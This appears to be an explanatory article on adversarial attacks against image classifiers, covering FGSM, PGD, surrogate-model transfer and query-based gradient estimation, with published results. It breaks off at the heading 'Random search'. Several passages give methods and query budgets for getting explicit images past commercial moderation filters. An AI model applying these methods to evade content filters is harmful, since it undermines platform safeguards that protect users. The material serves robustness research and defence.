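# Adversarial attacks on deployed image classifiers and defences trained on the attacks that are found

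## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can know

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as types of road sign, or "explicit" and "not explicit". Companies use classifiers to screen uploads, recognise faces and help cars interpret the road. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person can still see what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found changes too slight to notice that made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich". Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), two commercial nudity detectors stopped flagging an explicit picture after a small perturbation.

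The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. How well this protects a deployed classifier depends on which attacks the developer trained on and how much an attacker can find out about the system.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Each usually comes from an 8-bit file as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these values through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation after each, and ends with one score z for every class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

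p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how bad the prediction is. For classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the network's parameters θ, the image x and the label y. During training, a developer keeps the images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, an attacker instead keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each pixel value in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises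 when that value increases slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, produces all 150,528 entries in one go. Anyone who has the parameters can therefore find out, with little computation, whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel will raise the loss.

### The perturbation budget

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They used a general-purpose optimiser, which had to weigh the size of the change against the loss over and over until the label flipped. Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most damage within it. Under this convention x′ is an adversarial example made from x if the model misclassifies x′ and

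max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the file's 255 brightness steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general definition that allows any measure of distance in place of the largest pixel change. It also states the underlying assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture really shows. Some authors also require that the model classified x correctly to begin with. An attack may aim for any wrong label (untargeted) or a particular one (targeted). Someone trying to get past a nudity filter needs the label to switch from "explicit" to "safe".

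Whether a budget counts as small depends on the pictures. Handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, often stay readable when every pixel's value changes by 0.3. Carlini and colleagues note that a change of 0.2 is enough to make most of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, unrecognisable.

A great deal falls outside the convention. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, it rules out a small sticker that changes a few pixels completely. It also rules out most blurring, rotation and recolouring, even where no viewer would be confused. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) cites attacks on stop signs with carefully placed patches and on face recognition with modified eyeglass frames, and adds an attack made of artificial snow. Light snowfall, once optimised against the classifier, did more harm than heavy snowfall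 at random. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, got pictures past three commercial moderation services with blur, speckle and inverted colours, without computing a gradient at all. (They use the letter ε too, but for settings such as the radius of the blur.)

Carlini and colleagues concede that a limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel is a poor match for real threats. They defend the limit because it gives researchers something exact to test, and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. But a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still misclassify an object with a sticker on it.

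### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. (Values that leave the range from 0 to 1 are set to the nearest end of it.) Ignoring the sizes makes sense under a per-pixel limit because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move, so even a pixel with a tiny gradient may as well move the full amount. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

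FGSM is a single-step attack. It relies on the gradient at the original image remaining a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget, which is often untrue. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget ε. At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image xᵗ, moves every value by a small amount α, and clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. This clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual test. Its hardest attack on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

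PGD has not been proven to find the worst image within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that it comes close to what any gradient-based search could find. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images, the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, although the resulting images were far apart. Their training method minimises the loss that PGD maximises. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

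### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score increases most when every entry of η equals ε with the sign of the matching weight. The increase is then ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

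Take an image of 150,528 values, let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. No single pixel can move the score by more than about 0.00003. Aligned changes all push the same way and add up:

0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the pushes cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

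0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.012

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one is 388 times as effective. Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct answer in a two-class problem, and the model initially gives that answer a probability of 90%. The aligned perturbation lowers the probability to about 7%, while the random one moves it up or down by about a tenth of a percentage point.

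Measurements are consistent with this explanation. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. For a truly linear model, FGSM gives the exact optimal attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25.

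Many deep networks are nonlinear overall but built from linear pieces. The popular ReLU unit passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so a network of such units is a patchwork of linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers favour near-linear behaviour because it makes networks easier to train, but that it also makes them vulnerable to attack. The success of FGSM against ordinary networks supports their argument.

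Other measurements suggest that the linear argument is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay on different linear pieces, and the line crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, which seems slightly too strong, since the gradient could change many times along the line and still point in roughly the same direction. But Mądry and colleagues also found damaging perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, where a linear model would predict a lower loss. And if the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget, FGSM would already reach the maximum and PGD could add nothing, yet PGD adds a good deal against adversarially trained networks. The linear argument explains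 how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a wrong answer, but it is a poor guide to how robust a defended network is.

### Levels of access

Computing the gradient used by FGSM and PGD requires the model's parameters. An attack computed with full knowledge of the target's parameters is a white-box attack, and any attack made without them is a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds a "gray-box" category in its taxonomy of attacks, which includes attackers who know the network's design but not its parameters. These attackers cannot compute the target's gradient, so they are still limited to black-box attacks in the sense used here.

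Black-box attackers differ in what they get back from the target:

- With scores, an attacker can change an image slightly, see how the confidence moves, and so estimate the gradient numerically.
- With labels only, the attacker learns nothing until the answer flips, and has to feel along the boundary between two classes. Carlini and colleagues describe black-box attacks of more than 100,000 queries as nothing unusual.
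- With no queries at all, the attacker must finish the image before sending it, usually by computing it on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, and hoping that it carries over.

A deployed service normally keeps its parameters private and returns something between full scores and a bare label. Alecci and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which returns yes-or-no flags and a confidence score for each category, Amazon Rekognition, which returns labels with confidences, and Google's SafeSearch, which returns a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) also used services from Azure, Tencent and Alibaba, which return a severity level, a recommendation such as "review" or "block", and a risk grade, respectively. A coarse grade gives an attacker much less information than a decimal score, because most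 small changes to the image don't change the grade. Someone who can see only whether a platform accepts or rejects an upload has just a label. Query limits also matter, but they are not always strict. Alecci and colleagues sent roughly 600,000 queries to moderation services for a single study.

Most research tests white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They argue that a defence should rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out through queries. A network's parameters are hard to replace, since doing so means training again. Another reason to test white-box attacks is that a model that resists all of them within a given budget also resists every black-box attack within it, while the converse is not true. Still,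 Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence built to stop outsiders from fooling one particular filter needs a different evaluation from a study of the worst case. Many of the defences that matter for deployed classifiers have this narrower aim.

### Accuracy, with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack works, and researchers usually count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Alecci and colleagues adapt this rate to moderation by counting images that a service flagged before the attack and let through after it, so they don't have to decide what the correct label was.

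Results for one CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, show how much the stated attack matters. Every row under attack uses this network and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Model on which the attack was computed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Independent copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
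| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this network as either 86% or 46% robust. The attack success rate is about 1.5% in the second row and 48% in the last, counting only images the network first classified correctly and assuming that no attack accidentally corrects a mistake. Even "transferred attack at 16/255" is too vague, because accuracy also depends on how the surrogates were trained. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports that a set of adversarially trained classifiers attacked at that budget averaged 48.09% accuracy when the surrogates had ordinary training and 13.16% when the surrogates were adversarially trained.

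The perturbation budget alone can make an accuracy figure meaningless. Uri Shaham and colleagues once reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7, but that figure reflected a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, which makes the images impossible for any classifier to tell apart.

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper limit. A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that image, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would work. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a library of attack code, gives an extreme example. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and 1,000 attacks, and each attack fools the model on only one image, different for each attack. Robust accuracy is 99.9% against each attack taken alone. But an attacker who can choose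 the right attack for each image succeeds on all of them, so the union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, is zero.

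## Finding attacks with a surrogate model

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters, and so cannot compute its gradient, can compute another model's gradient instead. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that digits altered to fool one network often fooled another, even when the second had a different design or was trained on different images. Researchers call this transferability. To use it, the attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, runs FGSM or PGD on it and sends the resulting image to the target.

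Roughly, transfer works because two classifiers trained for the same task on similar pictures depend on many of the same details, so a change that misleads one tends to push the other the same way. The strength of this tendency varies, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

A surrogate normally needs a large set of labelled training images, which an outsider may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by letting the target do the labelling. Their attacker sees only the label that the target returns for each image, and trains a surrogate, which they call a substitute, as follows:

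1. Collect a small seed set of suitable images, for instance ten pictures of each digit, and choose a network design that suits images.
2. Send every image in the set to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each one in the set, using x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)). Here c is the label the target gave to x, F_c is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is a fixed step, usually 0.1. Adding the new images doubles the set.
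5. Go back to step 2. After several rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The fourth step keeps the number of queries manageable. Papernot and colleagues first tried sending random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from the labels. The synthetic images instead lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels there give the most information about the boundaries between classes.

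The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images, and the service trained a network of undisclosed design that was 94.97% accurate. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad as the seed set. After six rounds and 6,400 labels, their substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute at ε = 0.3. Using 150 MNIST test digits as the seed set instead raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%.

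With this doubling, ten rounds from 100 images would take 102,400 labels. Extending only a random sample of the images after the third round cuts this to 3,600. Papernot and colleagues used this shortcut, together with a step that periodically changes direction, for the 2,000-label rows below. The percentages are the shares of adversarial digits that models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified, again at ε = 0.3. Logistic regression is a simple linear classifier.

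| Hosted model | Labels requested | Neural-network substitute | Logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These numbers are dated. The services trained models on whatever data customers uploaded, and the researchers attacked only models in their own accounts. The images were 28×28 digits, and the attack could change each pixel by almost a third of its range. The rates also include the digits that each hosted model misclassified without any attack, about 8% in both cases. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably explains why such a simple substitute did so well after 800 labels. When the researchers trained their own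 target on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the rates were 64% to 69% with the same limit on pixel changes.

The method remains more useful than the reported numbers. Only the substitute needs a gradient, so the target can be a model without one, such as a decision tree. The substitute and target can also have different designs. Papernot and colleagues say the substitute's design has a limited effect, though the misclassification rate at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. The three designs with the lowest rates had no convolutional layers, which scan small filters across a picture.

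An attacker who can get suitable data doesn't need to query the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained surrogates without querying the target, using 5,900 digits that were not in the target's training data, with their true labels. Attacks made on surrogates trained on a fifth of those digits transferred about as well. For everyday photographs, an attacker can download a trained network to use as the surrogate.

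### Several surrogates at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used this approach on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They downloaded five networks (three versions of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They measured the size of a perturbation by its root mean square, a kind of average change per pixel value, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255.

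Adversarial examples with tiny changes fooled the surrogate they were made on but rarely fooled other networks. With an average change of 1.2 to 1.6, each surrogate misclassified all 100 of its own adversarial examples, while the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. When the average change was large, about 23, accuracy on the other networks fell to between 5% and 39%. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 67% to 86%, so size alone does not explain the errors.

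All of these attacks were untargeted. When Liu and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, the surrogate gave that label every time, but the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct class, while a targeted one has to move it into one class out of a thousand, and the classes that lie beyond the correct one differ between networks. When fast-gradient attacks on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases.

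Their remedy was to attack several surrogates together. If p_i(t | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the desired label t, and the weights α_i add up to 1, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

−log Σ_i α_i p_i(t | x′)

An image that gets the same wrong answer from several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. Liu and colleagues left out one of five networks, computed the attack on the other four, and counted how often the omitted network gave the desired label.

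| Network left out as the target | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The four-surrogate images were altered more, by an average of about 30 instead of 23. But single-surrogate attacks with an average change of 31 still produced the desired label no more than 5% of the time, so the gain came from the extra surrogates. Some of that gain came from similarity between architectures, since the attack on each omitted ResNet was computed partly on two other ResNets. For untargeted attacks, using four surrogates reduced the omitted network's accuracy to at most 6%, with a smaller average change of about 17.

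Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels were unknown to them. Most of the untargeted examples worked. Of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16, 57% got labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% got labels close to the intended one. For those computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the results by eye because Clarifai's labels didn't match ImageNet's. In one successful targeted attack, they altered a picture of rose hips so that it would be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

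Attackers still use this method, with newer surrogates. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* perturbed pictures using an ensemble of public CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions. The perturbed pictures transferred to closed commercial systems, and even a screenshot of one misled reverse image search.

Attacks computed on a single surrogate without refinements transfer unreliably. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. A ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 7.5%. Plain FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. Momentum, random transformations of the image and changes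 to how gradients pass through skip connections all improve on these basic attacks.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much a transferred step gains if the target's loss is close to linear around the image. Suppose that the whole perturbation, measured as an ordinary straight-line distance, may have length r. A white-box attacker moves that distance along the target's gradient g and adds r‖g‖ to the loss, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. An attacker with a surrogate moves the same distance along the surrogate's gradient instead, and adds

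Δℓ ≈ r · ‖g‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

Take an image with just two pixel values and a target whose gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Let r be 0.1, so a white-box step adds 0.5 to the loss. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, 3), the attacker changes the pixels by 0.08 and 0.06, and the target's loss rises by 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.48. Other surrogates do worse:

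| Surrogate's gradient | Angle to the target's | Cosine | Step taken | Loss added to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0° | 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | 16° | 0.96 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.48 |
| (5, 0) | 53° | 0.6 | (0.10, 0) | 0.30 |
| (4, −3) | 90° | 0 | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 |

The calculation is slightly different under a per-pixel budget, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. The surrogate with gradient (4, 3) then works as well as the target's own gradient, since both signs match. With the surrogate whose gradient is (4, −3), the second sign is wrong, and the target's loss changes by ε × (3 − 4), a slight fall. Papernot and colleagues compared gradient signs in their digit experiments. Near the centre of the image, where the digit is, the signs for their substitute and target matched more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the agreement grew as the substitute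 was trained further.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on the digits 8 and 9, with several kinds of linear classifier and small neural networks. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and attacks transferred between them caused errors closer to those of white-box attacks. The formula also includes the size of the target's gradient, so targets with larger gradients should be easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. As predicted, models with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the learned function smooth, had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better than less regularised models of the same type. The strongly regularised models also made better surrogates, because their loss varied less from one training set to another.

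The formula fits large networks less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal, with average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04. With a cosine of 0.02, a transferred step should achieve 2% of the white-box gain. That is still about eight times what a random direction typically achieves among 150,528 pixel values, but it is small enough to be consistent with the failure of tiny perturbations to transfer. However, the formula assumes that the loss is linear, which is doubtful for perturbations large enough to transfer well.

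Taking more steps does not necessarily help an attack transfer to other models. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the gradients of the surrogate and the target can diverge further after the first few steps. This would explain why Wang and colleagues' ten-step attack was more effective than FGSM on the surrogate but less effective on other models.

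Some targets have no gradient for the surrogate's gradient to align with. Demontis and colleagues still fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees, with small perturbations computed on other models. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output from 9 to 8.

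### Nearby decision boundaries

A model's decision boundary is the surface in image space where its label changes. If two models have boundaries in nearly the same place, an attack that goes well past one will usually cross the other, even if the models' gradients differ at the starting image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They started from MNIST digits and moved in the adversarial direction computed on one neural network. On average, they reached that network's boundary after a distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. Their attacks moved a distance of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18, so they usually went past both boundaries. Adversarial training of the second network increased the distance between the boundaries only to 0.63. The boundaries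 were also close in random directions and along lines towards digits of another class, which suggests that the models had learned similar functions overall.

The same researchers estimated how many independent directions lead to a mistake. Their method uses the fact that, for any gradient, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve a fraction α of the gradient's effect. If a fifth of the full effect is enough for an attack to succeed, up to 25 such directions can exist. On one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the successful directions fooled the target 89% of the time. But a pair of convolutional networks shared only about two directions out of 15. Since two perpendicular attacks can both work, the tiny cosines reported by Liu and colleagues are less puzzling.

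Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of their ImageNet networks around a photograph of an anemone fish and found that they aligned closely with each other. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region, where it alone gave a wrong answer. An attack that stops in such a hole fools VGG-16 but not the other networks.

Boundary distances help describe transfer, but they don't explain why separately trained models have similar boundaries. The boundaries also don't match exactly. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports that random choices made during training can dramatically change a model's boundary, and so change whether a particular adversarial example transfers.

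Tramèr and colleagues also created a task where adversarial examples fail to transfer. They first trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Then they gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, because it multiplies pixel values together. After retraining, both classifiers were still easy to fool, the linear one with FGSM and the quadratic one by changing the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. Two models can therefore both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples, if they rely on different features.

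### Features that models share and people ignore

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a general explanation of why an attack found on one model also fools others. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Ears and tails are fairly robust, but photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the label and that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards anything predictive, so different models learn the same faint patterns, and an attack that reverses them fools all of these models.

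To test whether such patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on this set scored 63.3% on unmodified, correctly labelled test photographs, where guessing would score 10%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned classes.

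Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial alternative explanation. The perturbations may also contain weak traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy obtained in this way. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem because the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become cats. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong class, and although relying on them would have lowered the test score, the new network still reached 43.7%.

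The evidence on transfer itself is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as the explanation predicts, but this is a correlation across five designs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing useful from. These examples fit the proposed link between shared features and transfer, but they also prove that a model can have weaknesses of its own that do not come from the data.

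Results with adversarially trained surrogates are harder to explain by fragile features alone. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these features, so if they were the only source of transfer, adversarially trained networks should make poor surrogates. Yet Awad and colleagues found that attacks made with them transferred more widely. Using maps of which pixels influence the output, they linked this to the networks' focus on more meaningful parts of the picture. Ordinary networks focused on small areas that differed from model to model. Transferred attacks probably exploit whatever features the surrogate and the target share, including some that people use. For example, in one image from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the perturbation added a visible figure holding a cigarette and legible scraps of words.

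Which similarities between models matter for transfer may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that sharing a backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A theory that treats similarity as a single fixed property of two models would not predict this.

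More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs others, so an attacker can change the output through features unrelated to it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in synthetic settings with controlled amounts of overlap. PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlap, and models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

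## Finding attacks by querying the deployed system

An attack computed on a surrogate works only if the surrogate resembles the target, which the attacker cannot check in advance. If the target answers queries, the attacker can test images on the target itself. A query attack searches for an adversarial example by sending slightly different versions of an image and using the answers to decide what to change next. Papernot and colleagues also queried the target, but used the answers to train a surrogate.

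### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose that a service returns a probability for every class. The attacker can then compute the loss for any image, though not its gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the gradient by finite differences. For each pixel value i, they raised the value by a small amount h, lowered it by the same amount, and compared the results:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

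Here e_i is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and h was 0.0001. (One brightness step in an 8-bit file is about 0.004, so the method as tested needs a target that accepts finer values than ordinary image files contain.)

Estimating each entry of the gradient takes two queries. Inception-v3, the ImageNet network under attack, accepts images of 299×299 pixels with three colour channels, so estimating a full gradient takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take almost 11 million.

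Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated only 128 entries of the gradient at a time and immediately updated the corresponding values in the perturbation. They also limited the perturbation to a 32×32 pattern, enlarged to cover the picture, which left 3,072 values to choose instead of 268,203. The attack kept the straight-line size of the perturbation small, without a fixed ε. It fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs, using at most 192,000 estimated entries, or 384,000 queries, for each. The perturbations were about three times as large as those of a comparable white-box attack. Getting a chosen label was harder, and changing "bagel" to "grand piano" took about 3.9 million queries.

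The attack was resource-intensive but reliable. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Zhang and colleagues made the classifier give a wrong label of their choice in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the better of two attacks that used a substitute model.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. They drew a random direction u, with an independent, normally distributed entry for each pixel value, and measured the slope along it with one pair of queries. Averaging over n directions gives

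∇ₓL ≈ (1 / 2σn) Σ_k [L(x + σu_k) − L(x − σu_k)] u_k

where σ is the size of the change, 0.001 in their experiments.

The two-pixel target from the previous section has gradient (3, 4). For simplicity, each entry of u is 1 or −1 here. The slope along (1, 1) is 3 + 4 = 7, so one pair of queries gives the estimate 7 × (1, 1) = (7, 7). The sizes are wrong but both signs are right, and FGSM and PGD use only the signs. The slope along (1, −1) is 3 − 4 = −1, so a second pair gives −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the exact gradient.

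An attacker can test far fewer directions than a real image has pixel values. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. An attacker who used these to test single pixel values would know which way to move 25 values out of 268,203. If all the gradient's entries are about the same size and the loss is linear, moving those 25 achieves 0.009% of the gain from FGSM. Under the same assumptions, testing 25 random directions gives the correct sign for about 50.4% of all the values, compared with 50% from guessing. Moving every value accordingly achieves about 0.8% of the FGSM gain, some 80 times as much for the same number of queries. These gains add up because the attack makes a new estimate at every step.

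The final signs don't all have to be correct either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite earlier findings that correct signs for the top 20% to 30% of gradient entries are enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested how much the attacker's success depends on what the target returns. In all their attacks, they tried to make Inception-v3 predict a randomly chosen label, with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

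| Information returned by the target | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the second case, the classifier returns a score for the desired label only when that label ranks first. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of the desired class and alternates between raising its score and bringing the image closer to the original. In the third case, the classifier returns no scores, so the attacker adds slight noise to the image 50 times and counts how often the classifier still returns the desired label. Each gradient estimate takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries.

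They used the second method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a varying number of labels with confidence scores. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service also returned "snow", "winter" and "ice", which were correct. No pixel value differed from the original photograph of the skiers by more than 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the image took about 20,000 queries.

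### Random search

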